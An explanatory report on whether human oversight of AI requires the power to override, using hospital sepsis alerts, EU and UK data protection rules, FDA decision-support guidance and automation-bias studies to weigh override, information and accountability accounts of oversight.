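# Does human oversight of AI require the ability to override?

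## What human oversight means and what is in dispute

Human oversight means people supervising an AI system. Laws, technical standards and professional codes call for it where AI affects decisions about someone's health, job, benefits or liberty, generally because the software will sometimes be wrong and a person should be there to catch the error. They differ on what oversight requires. Some call for the power to override the system. Others call for a person who knows enough to judge its output, or for some person or institution to be accountable for the result.

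Researchers' definitions of oversight leave open whether it requires the ability to override. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, uses similar terms in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describing a person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary.

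The interventions that Gaube and colleagues list include flagging a case and escalating it to someone else, as well as correcting an output or halting a process, so the word "intervene" does not by itself support those who demand a power to override. A nurse who phones a doctor about a doubtful alert has intervened in this sense without overriding anything. Gaube and colleagues also hold that intervening takes some causal influence, but a person can influence who hears about a problem without having power over the output.

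Hospitals are a useful place to study this question, because clinicians have used advisory software for decades and researchers have measured what they do with the advice.

### Clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician, and sometimes a patient, information or recommendations about a particular person's care. *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from the US government's health-IT office (ONC), lists three components: medical knowledge in a form computers can use, data on the individual patient, and a system that combines the two in time to be useful.

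Most clinical decision support is mundane. For example, a warning appears when a doctor prescribes a drug that the patient's record lists as an allergy. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, more than 90% of US hospitals had electronic records with some decision support by 2017. Older systems apply rules that a programmer wrote. Newer ones learn patterns from past patients, which can make it hard to explain why a given warning appeared.

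A sepsis alert shows the whole chain from patient data to human decision. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the body's own organs, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, an alert that two emergency departments at UC San Diego switched on in December 2022. Every hour, the software uses a patient's laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and medicines to score the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. If the score passes a threshold, the software shows an alert with the main reasons for the score when a nurse opens the chart, but it does not treat the patient. The nurse can reply that she suspects no infection, that treatment or a work-up is already in progress, or that she will notify a doctor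 immediately.

Most of these alerts are false, as the hospital expected when it set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. In earlier work, only about 20% of alerts at that sensitivity were right. A nurse who dismissed every alert would therefore be right about four times in five, but would miss the sepsis cases the alerts correctly flag. Nurses promised to notify a doctor for more than half of the alerts and left about 6% unanswered. After the launch, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model projected without the alert. The study compared outcomes before and after the launch without randomising, so the alert may not account for the whole difference.

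The error rate of such tools can change. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model to one such tool to read the clinical notes when the score is uncertain. In live use, 58% of the new version's alerts were right, compared with 25% for the older version on the same patients. The new version still sends its alerts to a nurse.

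### Disregard, override, reverse, stop

People use "override" for at least four different acts.

To *disregard* an output is to leave it unused. The San Diego nurse disregards an alert when she clicks "no infection suspected", which silences it for eight hours but doesn't change the model.

To *override* is to replace the system's output or action with a different human decision. The difference between overriding and disregarding becomes clear when software acts by itself. Suppose the hospital had let the alert order a blood test and move the patient to the top of the doctor's list. Ignoring the screen would not undo these actions, so somebody would have to cancel the order and restore the list.

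To *reverse* an output is to undo an effect it has already had. A clerk can correct a wrong entry in a record the next morning, but nobody can take back a dose of antibiotic once it has been given.

To *stop* is to halt the system itself in a safe state. This is rarely a bedside nurse's decision, because switching off a hospital-wide alert affects every patient in the building. It can also be unclear which state is safe. A train is safe standing still, but switching off a sepsis alert is hazardous if staff have come to rely on it. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write that participants discussing job-matching software found it hard to say what a "safe state" means for a system that does not run in real time.

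Official texts group these acts differently. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which contains the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act, lists "disregard, override or reverse" in one item and the stop button in another. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes intervention as overriding, suspending or disregarding an output. It separately lists "stop-the-line" authority, the right to halt the entire system without risk of reprisal.

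The bundling matters because disregarding advice requires no power over the software. When a system's output is only advice, a clinician is always formally free to disregard it. For most clinical decision support, the dispute is therefore about whether that freedom exists in practice.

The EDPS gives several reasons why staff who have the authority to override a system may not use it. They fear the consequences of rejecting a recommendation that later proves right, or feel unqualified to contradict a system that handles specialised data. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used software to sort job seekers into categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change a classification, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), cites EU data protection guidelines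 under which a decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies automated results without any actual influence on them.

### The loops, and automation bias

The phrases *human in the loop* and *human on the loop* recur in this debate. The first means that a person must act before the system's output takes effect, as when software waits for approval. The second means that a person watches while the system acts by itself and can step in, as when software goes ahead unless someone vetoes the action within thirty seconds. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch.

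One alert can involve both positions, depending on where the process is taken to begin and end. The San Diego software calculates its score without a nurse, but treatment waits for a clinician. Neither position amounts to oversight by itself. According to Baum and Laux, a person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without thinking, is in the loop but oversees nothing.

Thoughtless approval often results from *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, so the figures do not transfer directly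 to a working clinic.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the errors this bias causes into errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because no advice came. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, describes how clinicians can take the absence of an alert as reassurance. This is a problem for the view that oversight is mainly overriding, because when the software misses a case of sepsis, there is no alert to override.

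### Three answers

The *override answer* is that oversight requires causal power, meaning a real ability to change what the system does or what results from it. On this view, someone who watches the system closely but can change neither is not overseeing it.

Under the *information answer*, an overseer must above all know enough about the system and the case to tell when something is wrong. Without that knowledge, an overseer with the power to intervene can only guess when to use it. For a sepsis alert, the necessary information would include the measurements behind the score and how often alerts turn out to be false. Hospitals cannot always supply it. Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, reviewed eight studies and found that researchers seldom reported calibration, meaning whether, for example,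 about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% go on to develop sepsis.

The *accountability answer* is that somebody must have a duty to explain the outcome and face consequences for it. Its appeal is that no one can blame the computer, and that people who expect to explain themselves tend to take more care. The obvious worry is that this person becomes a scapegoat. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

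### Two distinctions

Much of the literature addresses the related question of what makes oversight effective. In 2024 Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for an effective overseer, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) puts in plain terms. The overseer needs the means to intervene (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise risks (epistemic access), command of her own conduct, which she may lack if exhausted or drunk (self-control), and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

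This list concerns what makes oversight effective, so it does not quite prove that oversight requires the power to override. A radiologist who misses a tumour has still read the scan, only badly. Langer and colleagues treat training, design and organisational conditions as things oversight needs to be effective, not as part of oversight itself. Baum and Laux include preparation in the definition, so on their account an unprepared person is not an overseer at all. Whether a powerless nurse is a poor overseer or no overseer depends partly on which definition is used, and an argument that switches between the two definitions will look stronger than it is.

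The other distinction is between necessary conditions, which oversight cannot exist without, and sufficient conditions, which guarantee it. The three answers do not conflict if each names only a necessary condition, since oversight might need all three things. They conflict when someone claims that one of the three is enough, or that one of the others is unnecessary.

This report asks whether the ability to override is necessary for oversight. Evidence that clinicians who are allowed to override an AI often fail to do so cannot settle this, because it shows at most that the ability is not sufficient. Showing that the ability is unnecessary would require a case of genuine oversight in which nobody could override the AI.

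### One alert on four wards

In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs the same sepsis software on four wards that differ only in how people are involved. When a patient's score passes the threshold, an alert prompts the nurse to begin the sepsis protocol: blood tests, a call to the doctor and a first dose of antibiotic under a standing order.

- **Score-only ward.** The nurse sees a number, 78, with no reasons and no error rate. She may dismiss it with a click. The hospital has made nobody answerable for what she decides.
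- **Protocol ward.** The nurse sees the inputs, the reasons and the error rates. She must start the protocol regardless, and nobody answers for the result.
- **Named-physician ward.** The nurse sees only the score and follows the alert. A named physician must afterwards explain the outcome to a review committee and bear the consequences.
- **Combined ward.** The nurse has the full information and may dismiss the alert, and a named physician answers for the outcome.

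If each answer is a claim that its own condition is *enough*, the verdicts are as follows.

| Ward | Override answer | Information answer | Accountability answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only | Oversight | Not oversight | Not oversight |
| Protocol | Not oversight | Oversight | Not oversight |
| Named-physician | Not oversight | Not oversight | Oversight |
| Combined | Oversight | Oversight | Oversight |

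If each is only a claim about what is *necessary*, every "not oversight" stands and every "oversight" weakens to "perhaps".

A nurse who sees only the score can still look at the patient and take a temperature, and a defender of the override answer may say that this is all she needs. The reply is that she knows the case but not the system, so she cannot tell whether the alert comes from a very sick patient or a faulty laboratory feed. Strictly speaking, she disregards the alert rather than overriding it, but when the system only gives advice, the effect on the patient is the same.

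The nurse on the protocol ward is in the loop because nothing starts until she starts it, but she has no say in whether to start it. Suppose she notices that the score is based on another patient's blood result. She still has to start the protocol, knowing it is a mistake. Supporters of the override answer will think this case is decisive. A supporter of the information answer can reply that she is able to report the error, but if anyone must act on her report, she already has a small power to change what happens next.

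On the named-physician ward, nobody can prevent a needless dose, and the explanation comes later. This is *retrospective review*, which means checking decisions after they have taken effect. Baum and Laux would place a periodic reviewer on the loop if the reviewer could change how the system behaves in future, but the physician in this example cannot. If the physician had authority over the threshold, the view that oversight requires the ability to override would be harder to apply, because the physician could change next week's alerts but not this patient's.

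Everyone agrees that the combined ward has oversight, so it cannot show which of the three conditions matters. That oversight may still be poor, because the nurse, with eleven patients at four in the morning, may click through every alert without reading the reasons.

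## The case that oversight requires the power to override

The argument for the override answer has three steps:

1. Oversight exists to reduce harm.
2. A person who sees an error but cannot change the outcome reduces no harm.
3. An overseer must therefore be able to change the outcome.

Few people dispute step 1. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the aim of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risk. Step 2 is persuasive because of cases like the protocol ward, where the nurse has to start treatment even when she knows the alert is a mistake. Her patient gets the same needless antibiotic he would have got if nobody had looked at the screen.

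In the conclusion, "change the outcome" could mean overriding in the strict sense or doing anything that makes a difference to the patient, such as ignoring a suggestion or persuading a doctor to cancel an order. The three steps support only the broader meaning, because any of these acts would spare the patient the dose.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They take the aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

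*Causal power* is the ability to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world, which here means the system, its effects and above all the risk. How much power an overseer needs depends on the setting. A factory robot might need a stop button. For software that recommends applicants to a university admissions committee, it might be enough that the overseer can overwrite or disregard a recommendation and then tell the provider about the problem. Someone who can only observe lacks causal power, as does someone who has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or interventions that her workplace routinely ignores. An unattractive option, such as stopping a whole production line at high expense, still counts as real.

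*Epistemic access* means knowing enough to recognise a risk and to identify some action that would reduce it. The knowledge need not be perfect. A nurse responding to a sepsis alert does not need to understand the model's mathematics, but she needs some idea of how often it is wrong and what she can do about a wrong alert.

*Self-control* means the overseer can choose any course of action open to her and follow it through. The job itself can prevent this, for example if watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

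*Fitting intentions* means the overseer wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the interests of the people affected. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overwrites its output whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This overseer has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call an overseer effective when she is effective enough for her setting. They also hold that their first three conditions for effective oversight are exactly what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, a hospital cannot make a nurse morally responsible for a dose she had no power to prevent, even if her job description assigns her that responsibility.

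The claim that each condition is necessary is easier to defend than the claim that the four together are enough. Sterz and colleagues reached their list by reasoning about what reducing a risk involves, without measuring how real overseers perform, and they deliberately left terms such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague so that the list would apply in many settings. This vagueness makes it hard to refute the claim that the four are enough. If a well-informed, alert and conscientious nurse with the power to cancel an order still misses an error, a defender can always reply that her knowledge was not quite sufficient.

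Sterz and colleagues understand causal power broadly. Being able to disregard a system's recommendation can be enough, and so can being able to act on the system's effects without intervening in the system itself. They therefore require some power over the outcome, but not always the power to override in the strict sense.

### Power that is necessary but not enough

Later work has kept this structure. Gaube and colleagues, whose definition of oversight came out of the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, call for intervention when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that action is needed. They define effectiveness as how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harms. Citing Sterz and colleagues, they say that the capacity to intervene depends on understanding as well as causal influence.

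They also distinguish an overseer's capability from the feasibility of the intervention. Capability includes her authority, skill and willingness to act. Feasibility includes the time and effort an intervention takes, what it costs and whether it addresses the risk. A nurse may have full authority to dismiss an alert but no time to examine the patient first.

In medicine, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen propose a similar list in a 2026 comment in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Duke Health's summary, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they name four conditions that make a clinician's judgment an effective safeguard for patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene.

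Two of these four conditions concern power, namely the authority to "challenge" a recommendation and the practical ability to intervene. A junior doctor may have permission to cancel an automatic order but no access to the screen where she could do it, or access but no permission. Authority to challenge a recommendation is also weaker than authority to replace it, since a person can challenge a decision by objecting to it. The power to replace it therefore has to come from the practical ability to intervene.

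None of these authors thinks the power to override is enough. The EDPS describes two cases that show why. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was there to take over, but she was watching a television show on her phone. In Australia, the Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax data and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff could in theory override it and understood enough to do so, but managers set targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the driver lacked self-control, and the Robodebt staff lacked fitting intentions, largely because of how their employer ran the office.

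### What data protection law requires

The clearest legal version of the requirement is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

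Under European regulators' guidance, an organisation cannot escape the rule through token human involvement, such as having someone click "approve". The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. The regulators ask the same of whoever reviews a contested decision. A decision therefore remains solely automated if the reviewer has no authority to change it, however carefully she reads the file. This goes further than Sterz and colleagues, who consider a powerless overseer merely ineffective.

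The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they replace a general prohibition with a more permissive system built on safeguards.

The Act says little about what makes involvement meaningful, so much depends on the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things that the person involved should do or have:

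- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have "discretion and authority to alter the decision";
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The review must come before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because it happens long before any particular decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough either, since the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The ICO's example of adequate involvement is a manager who reviews clocking-in data before deciding whether to warn an employee about lateness.

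The UK reform gives hospitals less freedom than most organisations because it keeps restrictions on specially protected data, which includes health data. A hospital that let software make significant decisions from patients' records would need either the patients' explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. The restriction does not apply to an alert that a nurse is free to dismiss, provided she really does judge each case.

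All this guidance is provisional. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says that the regulator will withdraw the previous version only when it has finalised the new one, and that a statutory code of practice will follow. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) also reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The EU has also considered loosening its rule. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the European Commission's "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law, would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft discussed by member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. These disputes are about when an organisation may leave a decision to software. The UK has relaxed its rules on this, but its regulator still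 asks for a person with authority to alter the decision wherever an organisation says that a human was involved.

However, data protection law supports the override answer less than it seems to. Article 22 is about whether a human took part in making a decision, not about what counts as oversight. A person who could not have changed the decision plainly did not take part in making it, but it doesn't follow that she could not oversee it. A referee's assessor in the stands makes none of the decisions on the pitch but still supervises the referee in some sense.

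### Authority on paper

In its September 2025 *TechDispatch* on human oversight, the EDPS examines common assumptions about oversight and finds many of them too optimistic. It rejects, among others, the assumptions that human operators have the authority to decide and that they have appropriate mechanisms to override the system. The *TechDispatch* offers practical analysis and disclaims any legal interpretation.

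The EDPS cites the grades that British school-leavers received in 2020 as evidence against the assumption about authority. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades according to each school's past results, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS concludes that this made the oversight ineffective.

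The assumption about mechanisms fails for more ordinary reasons. An operator may notice an error too late because the interface hides relevant information, or the controls may be slow and confusing. In the Polish employment offices, advisers also had heavy workloads, poor training and no clear guidelines on when or how to change a classification. The system presented its results in a way that made it hard to tell whether they suited the person being advised.

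These criticisms of how organisations arrange oversight presuppose that the power to override is important. The EDPS gives override a larger role than its main source does. When it restates the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, it includes the ability to override in two of them, requiring that the system provide the means to override and that the operator have the agency to use them. It leaves out self-control, in the sense of staying awake and attentive.

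### Oversight, or only effective oversight?

The EDPS calls the oversight of Ofqual's algorithm ineffective, which suggests some oversight took place. The three-step argument, like the four conditions, starts from the purpose of oversight, so it shows only what makes oversight effective.

Sterz and colleagues define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, "typically with the authority to influence its operations or effects". The word "typically" allows for oversight without that authority. They also acknowledge that their paper is less helpful for deciding whether something is human oversight at all.

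A defender of the view that oversight requires the power to override can reply that doing a job badly is different from not being in a position to do it. On this view, the radiologist who misses a tumour oversees badly, while the nurse who has to start the protocol whatever she sees isn't in a position to oversee, because no skill or effort on her part could protect the patient.

This reply is good, and it fits the definition in Gaube and colleagues, which makes intervention part of oversight. But it shows only that an overseer needs some way to act on what she sees. The goalkeeper may catch the ball, punch it away or shout to a defender, and the comparison doesn't show that any one of these is essential.

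The distinction may matter little in practice to a lawmaker, because a statute that requires *effective* oversight requires whatever oversight needs to be effective, whether or not that is part of what the word means. It matters more to a hospital that wants to know whether an arrangement without an override is poor oversight, which better training or more staff could improve, or not oversight at all.

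### Whether the overseer must hold the power herself

Step 2 of the argument, that a person who cannot change the outcome reduces no harm, is false if read literally. The nurse on the protocol ward could phone a doctor who can cancel the antibiotic. If the doctor cancels it in time, the patient avoids the dose because the nurse was watching.

The framework in Gaube and colleagues allows oversight to be distributed across people and organisations. It has a real-time layer, which deals with single outputs, a systemic layer, which can retrain or redesign the system, and a compliance layer, which enforces rules and contracts. Someone in the real-time layer who detects a risk she cannot reduce can raise it with another layer. Under this arrangement, the person who notices an error doesn't need the power to override the system, as long as someone else has it.

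Alerting someone is a real power only if the message arrives before the harm does and reaches a person who is able and likely to act. Sterz and colleagues' idea of a pseudo-option gives a usable test. The nurse can intervene by phone if the doctor normally answers within five minutes and the dose takes twenty minutes to prepare, but the phone only appears to give her that power if her calls go to a mailbox that somebody checks on Mondays.

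Splitting the job also introduces a weakness that a single overseer does not have. The nurse has seen the wrong blood result but the doctor has the authority, so the nurse must convince the doctor before the order can be stopped. A doctor who trusts the software more than the nurse may let it stand. A hospital's staff can therefore meet the four conditions between them and still fail to act in time for a particular patient.

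### Auditors and inspectors

Auditors and inspectors are a harder case for the view that oversight requires the power to override. A financial auditor cannot rewrite the accounts, and a hospital inspector cannot change what happened to a patient months earlier, but most people would say both exercise oversight. Writers on medical AI use the word in the same way. Gaube and colleagues count a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses among the overseers of a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes tools that act without prior human review while staff provide "asynchronous oversight", which can include checking selected actions shortly after they occur.

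One possible reply is that auditing is not oversight. Sterz and colleagues hold that monitoring a system's performance is not in itself part of human oversight, and the EDPS presents external audit as a check on whether oversight is working. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. On this view, the officers oversee the system and the auditors oversee the officers. But this reply defends the claim that oversight requires the power to override by narrowing the meaning of "oversight", and a hospital that already uses the word for its after-the-fact reviews has no reason to accept the narrower meaning.

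A more convincing argument is that an audit can help later patients, though not the one whose case the auditor examines. It can lead the hospital to adjust an alert threshold, retrain staff or withdraw a tool. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, a clinical lead suspends the software for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. An auditor whose findings have such consequences has causal power, which she exercises through other people.

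With this reply, the override answer no longer holds in its strict form, because the auditor cannot replace the output in front of her. It requires only that an overseer's findings reach someone who can change what the system does or what happens as a result. The advisory group for Ofqual's algorithm did not meet even this weaker requirement, because it had no power over how Ofqual applied the algorithm and no one else had to act on its advice.

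Oversight without the power to override also permits a good deal of harm. The EDPS points out that if staff only review a sample of decisions afterwards, the damage may already be done, and people whose cases aren't sampled may never learn of an error. Supporters of an override requirement can fairly argue that audits protect patients in general but not the patient whose case is being decided, and that someone should be able to prevent an irreversible mistake at the time. This argument for a power to override in dangerous settings can succeed even if oversight is possible without one.

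An inspector who cannot give orders and reports to nobody in particular can still make people more careful, and so seems to reduce harm without any power. But her effect depends on someone caring what she finds, and an upcoming inspection does not make software score patients more accurately. The company that sells the software may well take more care, but mostly because a hospital that reads a bad report can stop buying it.

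## The case that oversight consists in access to information

A clinician can always decline advice from software that only advises. A nurse who thinks about each sepsis alert has the same power to dismiss it as a nurse who clicks through them all, so that power cannot distinguish judgment from rubber-stamping. If oversight consists in access to information, the difference is whether the nurse can see what the advice is based on. Without that information, she can still agree or disagree with the advice, but she has no way to assess it.

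Suppose that 20 of every 100 alerts are right, roughly the rate the San Diego hospital expected. A nurse who dismisses half of them without knowing which are wrong will, on average, dismiss 10 real cases of sepsis and 40 false alarms. Of the 50 alerts she acts on, 10 are right, which is still 20%, so dismissing the other 50 has not made the alerts she follows more reliable. To do better, she needs information that distinguishes the true alerts from the false ones.

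Examining the patient will supply some of that, but it won't reveal a data error behind the score or the tool's poor performance in people with kidney disease.

"Information" can mean the data behind a particular output, the system's track record, or an explanation of how the model produced the output from the data. Calls for transparency often don't distinguish between these, although a clinician could have any one of them without the others.

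### The four criteria of the Cures Act

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 contains the clearest legal version of the view that oversight consists in access to information. As the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the Act removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. This matters to developers because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and can require clearance or approval before a company sells one.

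Software must meet all four of the Act's criteria to escape. The FDA sets out its reading of them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. **The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.** A program that looks for a nodule on a CT scan fails. A single glucose result from a laboratory is ordinary medical information, but a continuous monitor's readings form a pattern, so a program that analyses those fails too.
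2. **It displays, analyses or prints medical information.** This covers facts about the patient, such as symptoms and test results, and general material such as clinical guidelines.
3. **It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.** Software that advises patients or their carers fails. So does software meant to replace or direct the professional's judgment.
4. **It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.** The purpose is that she should not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a particular patient.

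On one reading, the Act divides the checking between clinicians and the FDA, which has authority to check the software only where the clinician can't check the advice herself.

This only partly supports the information answer. The third criterion reserves the decision for the professional, so a program that explained itself perfectly and then started the treatment on its own would not qualify. The argument at the start of this section also assumes that the clinician can decline. It shows that she needs information when she can decline, but not that she could oversee the software if she could not decline.

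The fourth criterion also concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a developer can meet it even if no clinician ever reviews anything.

### What the FDA wants clinicians to see

The guidance now in force dates from 29 January 2026. It does not bind developers, who may satisfy the fourth criterion in some other way, but it shows in detail what the FDA thinks a reviewable basis looks like. The agency recommends that developers disclose:

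- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is for;
- the data it needs, including how to obtain them and how good they must be;
- how the developer built and validated the algorithm, which data it used and what the clinical studies found;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the input.

All this should be in plain language, with the most useful information first, and the FDA makes no exception for complex or proprietary software.

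The agency's examples show how demanding this is. A program that recommends chemotherapy drugs after searching a database of clinical studies can pass, because it identifies the studies, summarises how strong each one is and shows which best match the patient. A similar program for depression treatments fails because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the closest matches.

Another program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and published a summary of its performance. It still fails because the doctor cannot tell which items in the record it uses, which variables led to the recommendation, or whether the test cases were independent of the training cases and resembled her patients.

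The FDA also holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It lists a sepsis alarm among its examples of devices. Such an alarm would not be exempt even if it showed the nurse the main reasons for its score, as the San Diego alert does.

The FDA reached this position by revising its 2022 guidance. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency issued its revision on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this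 size. The 29 January version only deleted some leftover wording.

Two of the changes bear on oversight. The 2022 guidance excluded software for urgent decisions under the third criterion, on the ground that it did more than support a professional. The new guidance excludes it under the fourth, so the stated reason is now that the professional has no time to review the advice.

The other change concerns software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA still reads the third criterion as requiring options rather than one specific output. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. This policy can cover a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours.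 The FDA has therefore relaxed its requirement that clinicians get several options, but still requires that they be able to review the advice.

### Source attributes, and their repeal

A separate federal rule, issued by the government's health-IT office (ONC, 2024), went further in prescribing what clinicians should be able to look up. It revised the standards that electronic record software must meet for federal certification. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These attributes covered who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer would maintain it.

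The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label. The disclosures reached most of American medicine, since HHS (2023), the federal health department, said more than 96% of hospitals used certified software. The American Medical Association and the American Medical Informatics Association have also called for transparency about AI tools.

ONC repealed the requirement in its *HTI-5* rule, published on 28 October 2026, which removed every source attribute and a duty on developers to manage the risks of predictive tools. According to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the change takes effect on 28 December 2026, so both requirements still apply in early December.

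When ONC proposed the repeal, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. In the final rule, it relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026).

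The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). Other hospitals and clinicians objected that the repeal would leave them to vet AI tools themselves. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) notes that ONC may return to the subject in its next rule, but it is unclear whether ONC would bring back any disclosure duty.

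The developers' reports deserve some caution because they come from the companies that bore the cost of the rule, and because the requirement was less than a year old when ONC proposed to drop it. Still, the finding is believable, since few nurses will open a page of validation statistics in the middle of a shift.

If this objection is right, it weakens the idea that making information available is enough for oversight much more than the idea that somebody needs the information. For example, a hospital committee choosing between two sepsis tools can use a validation result that no nurse reads.

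### Whether explanations protect clinicians

If seeing the basis of advice lets people judge it, clinicians who get an explanation should be better at spotting bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised experiment published in *JAMA*.

The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in the United States. They read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each case, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They did two cases unaided and then six with predictions from an AI model. In three of those six, the researchers had biased the model, for example towards pneumonia when the patient was very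 old. About half the participants also saw an explanation, a heat map marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The AI changed their accuracy as follows, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations did little to protect clinicians from the biased model. The improvement of about 2 points was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A modest benefit is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the harm the biased model did.

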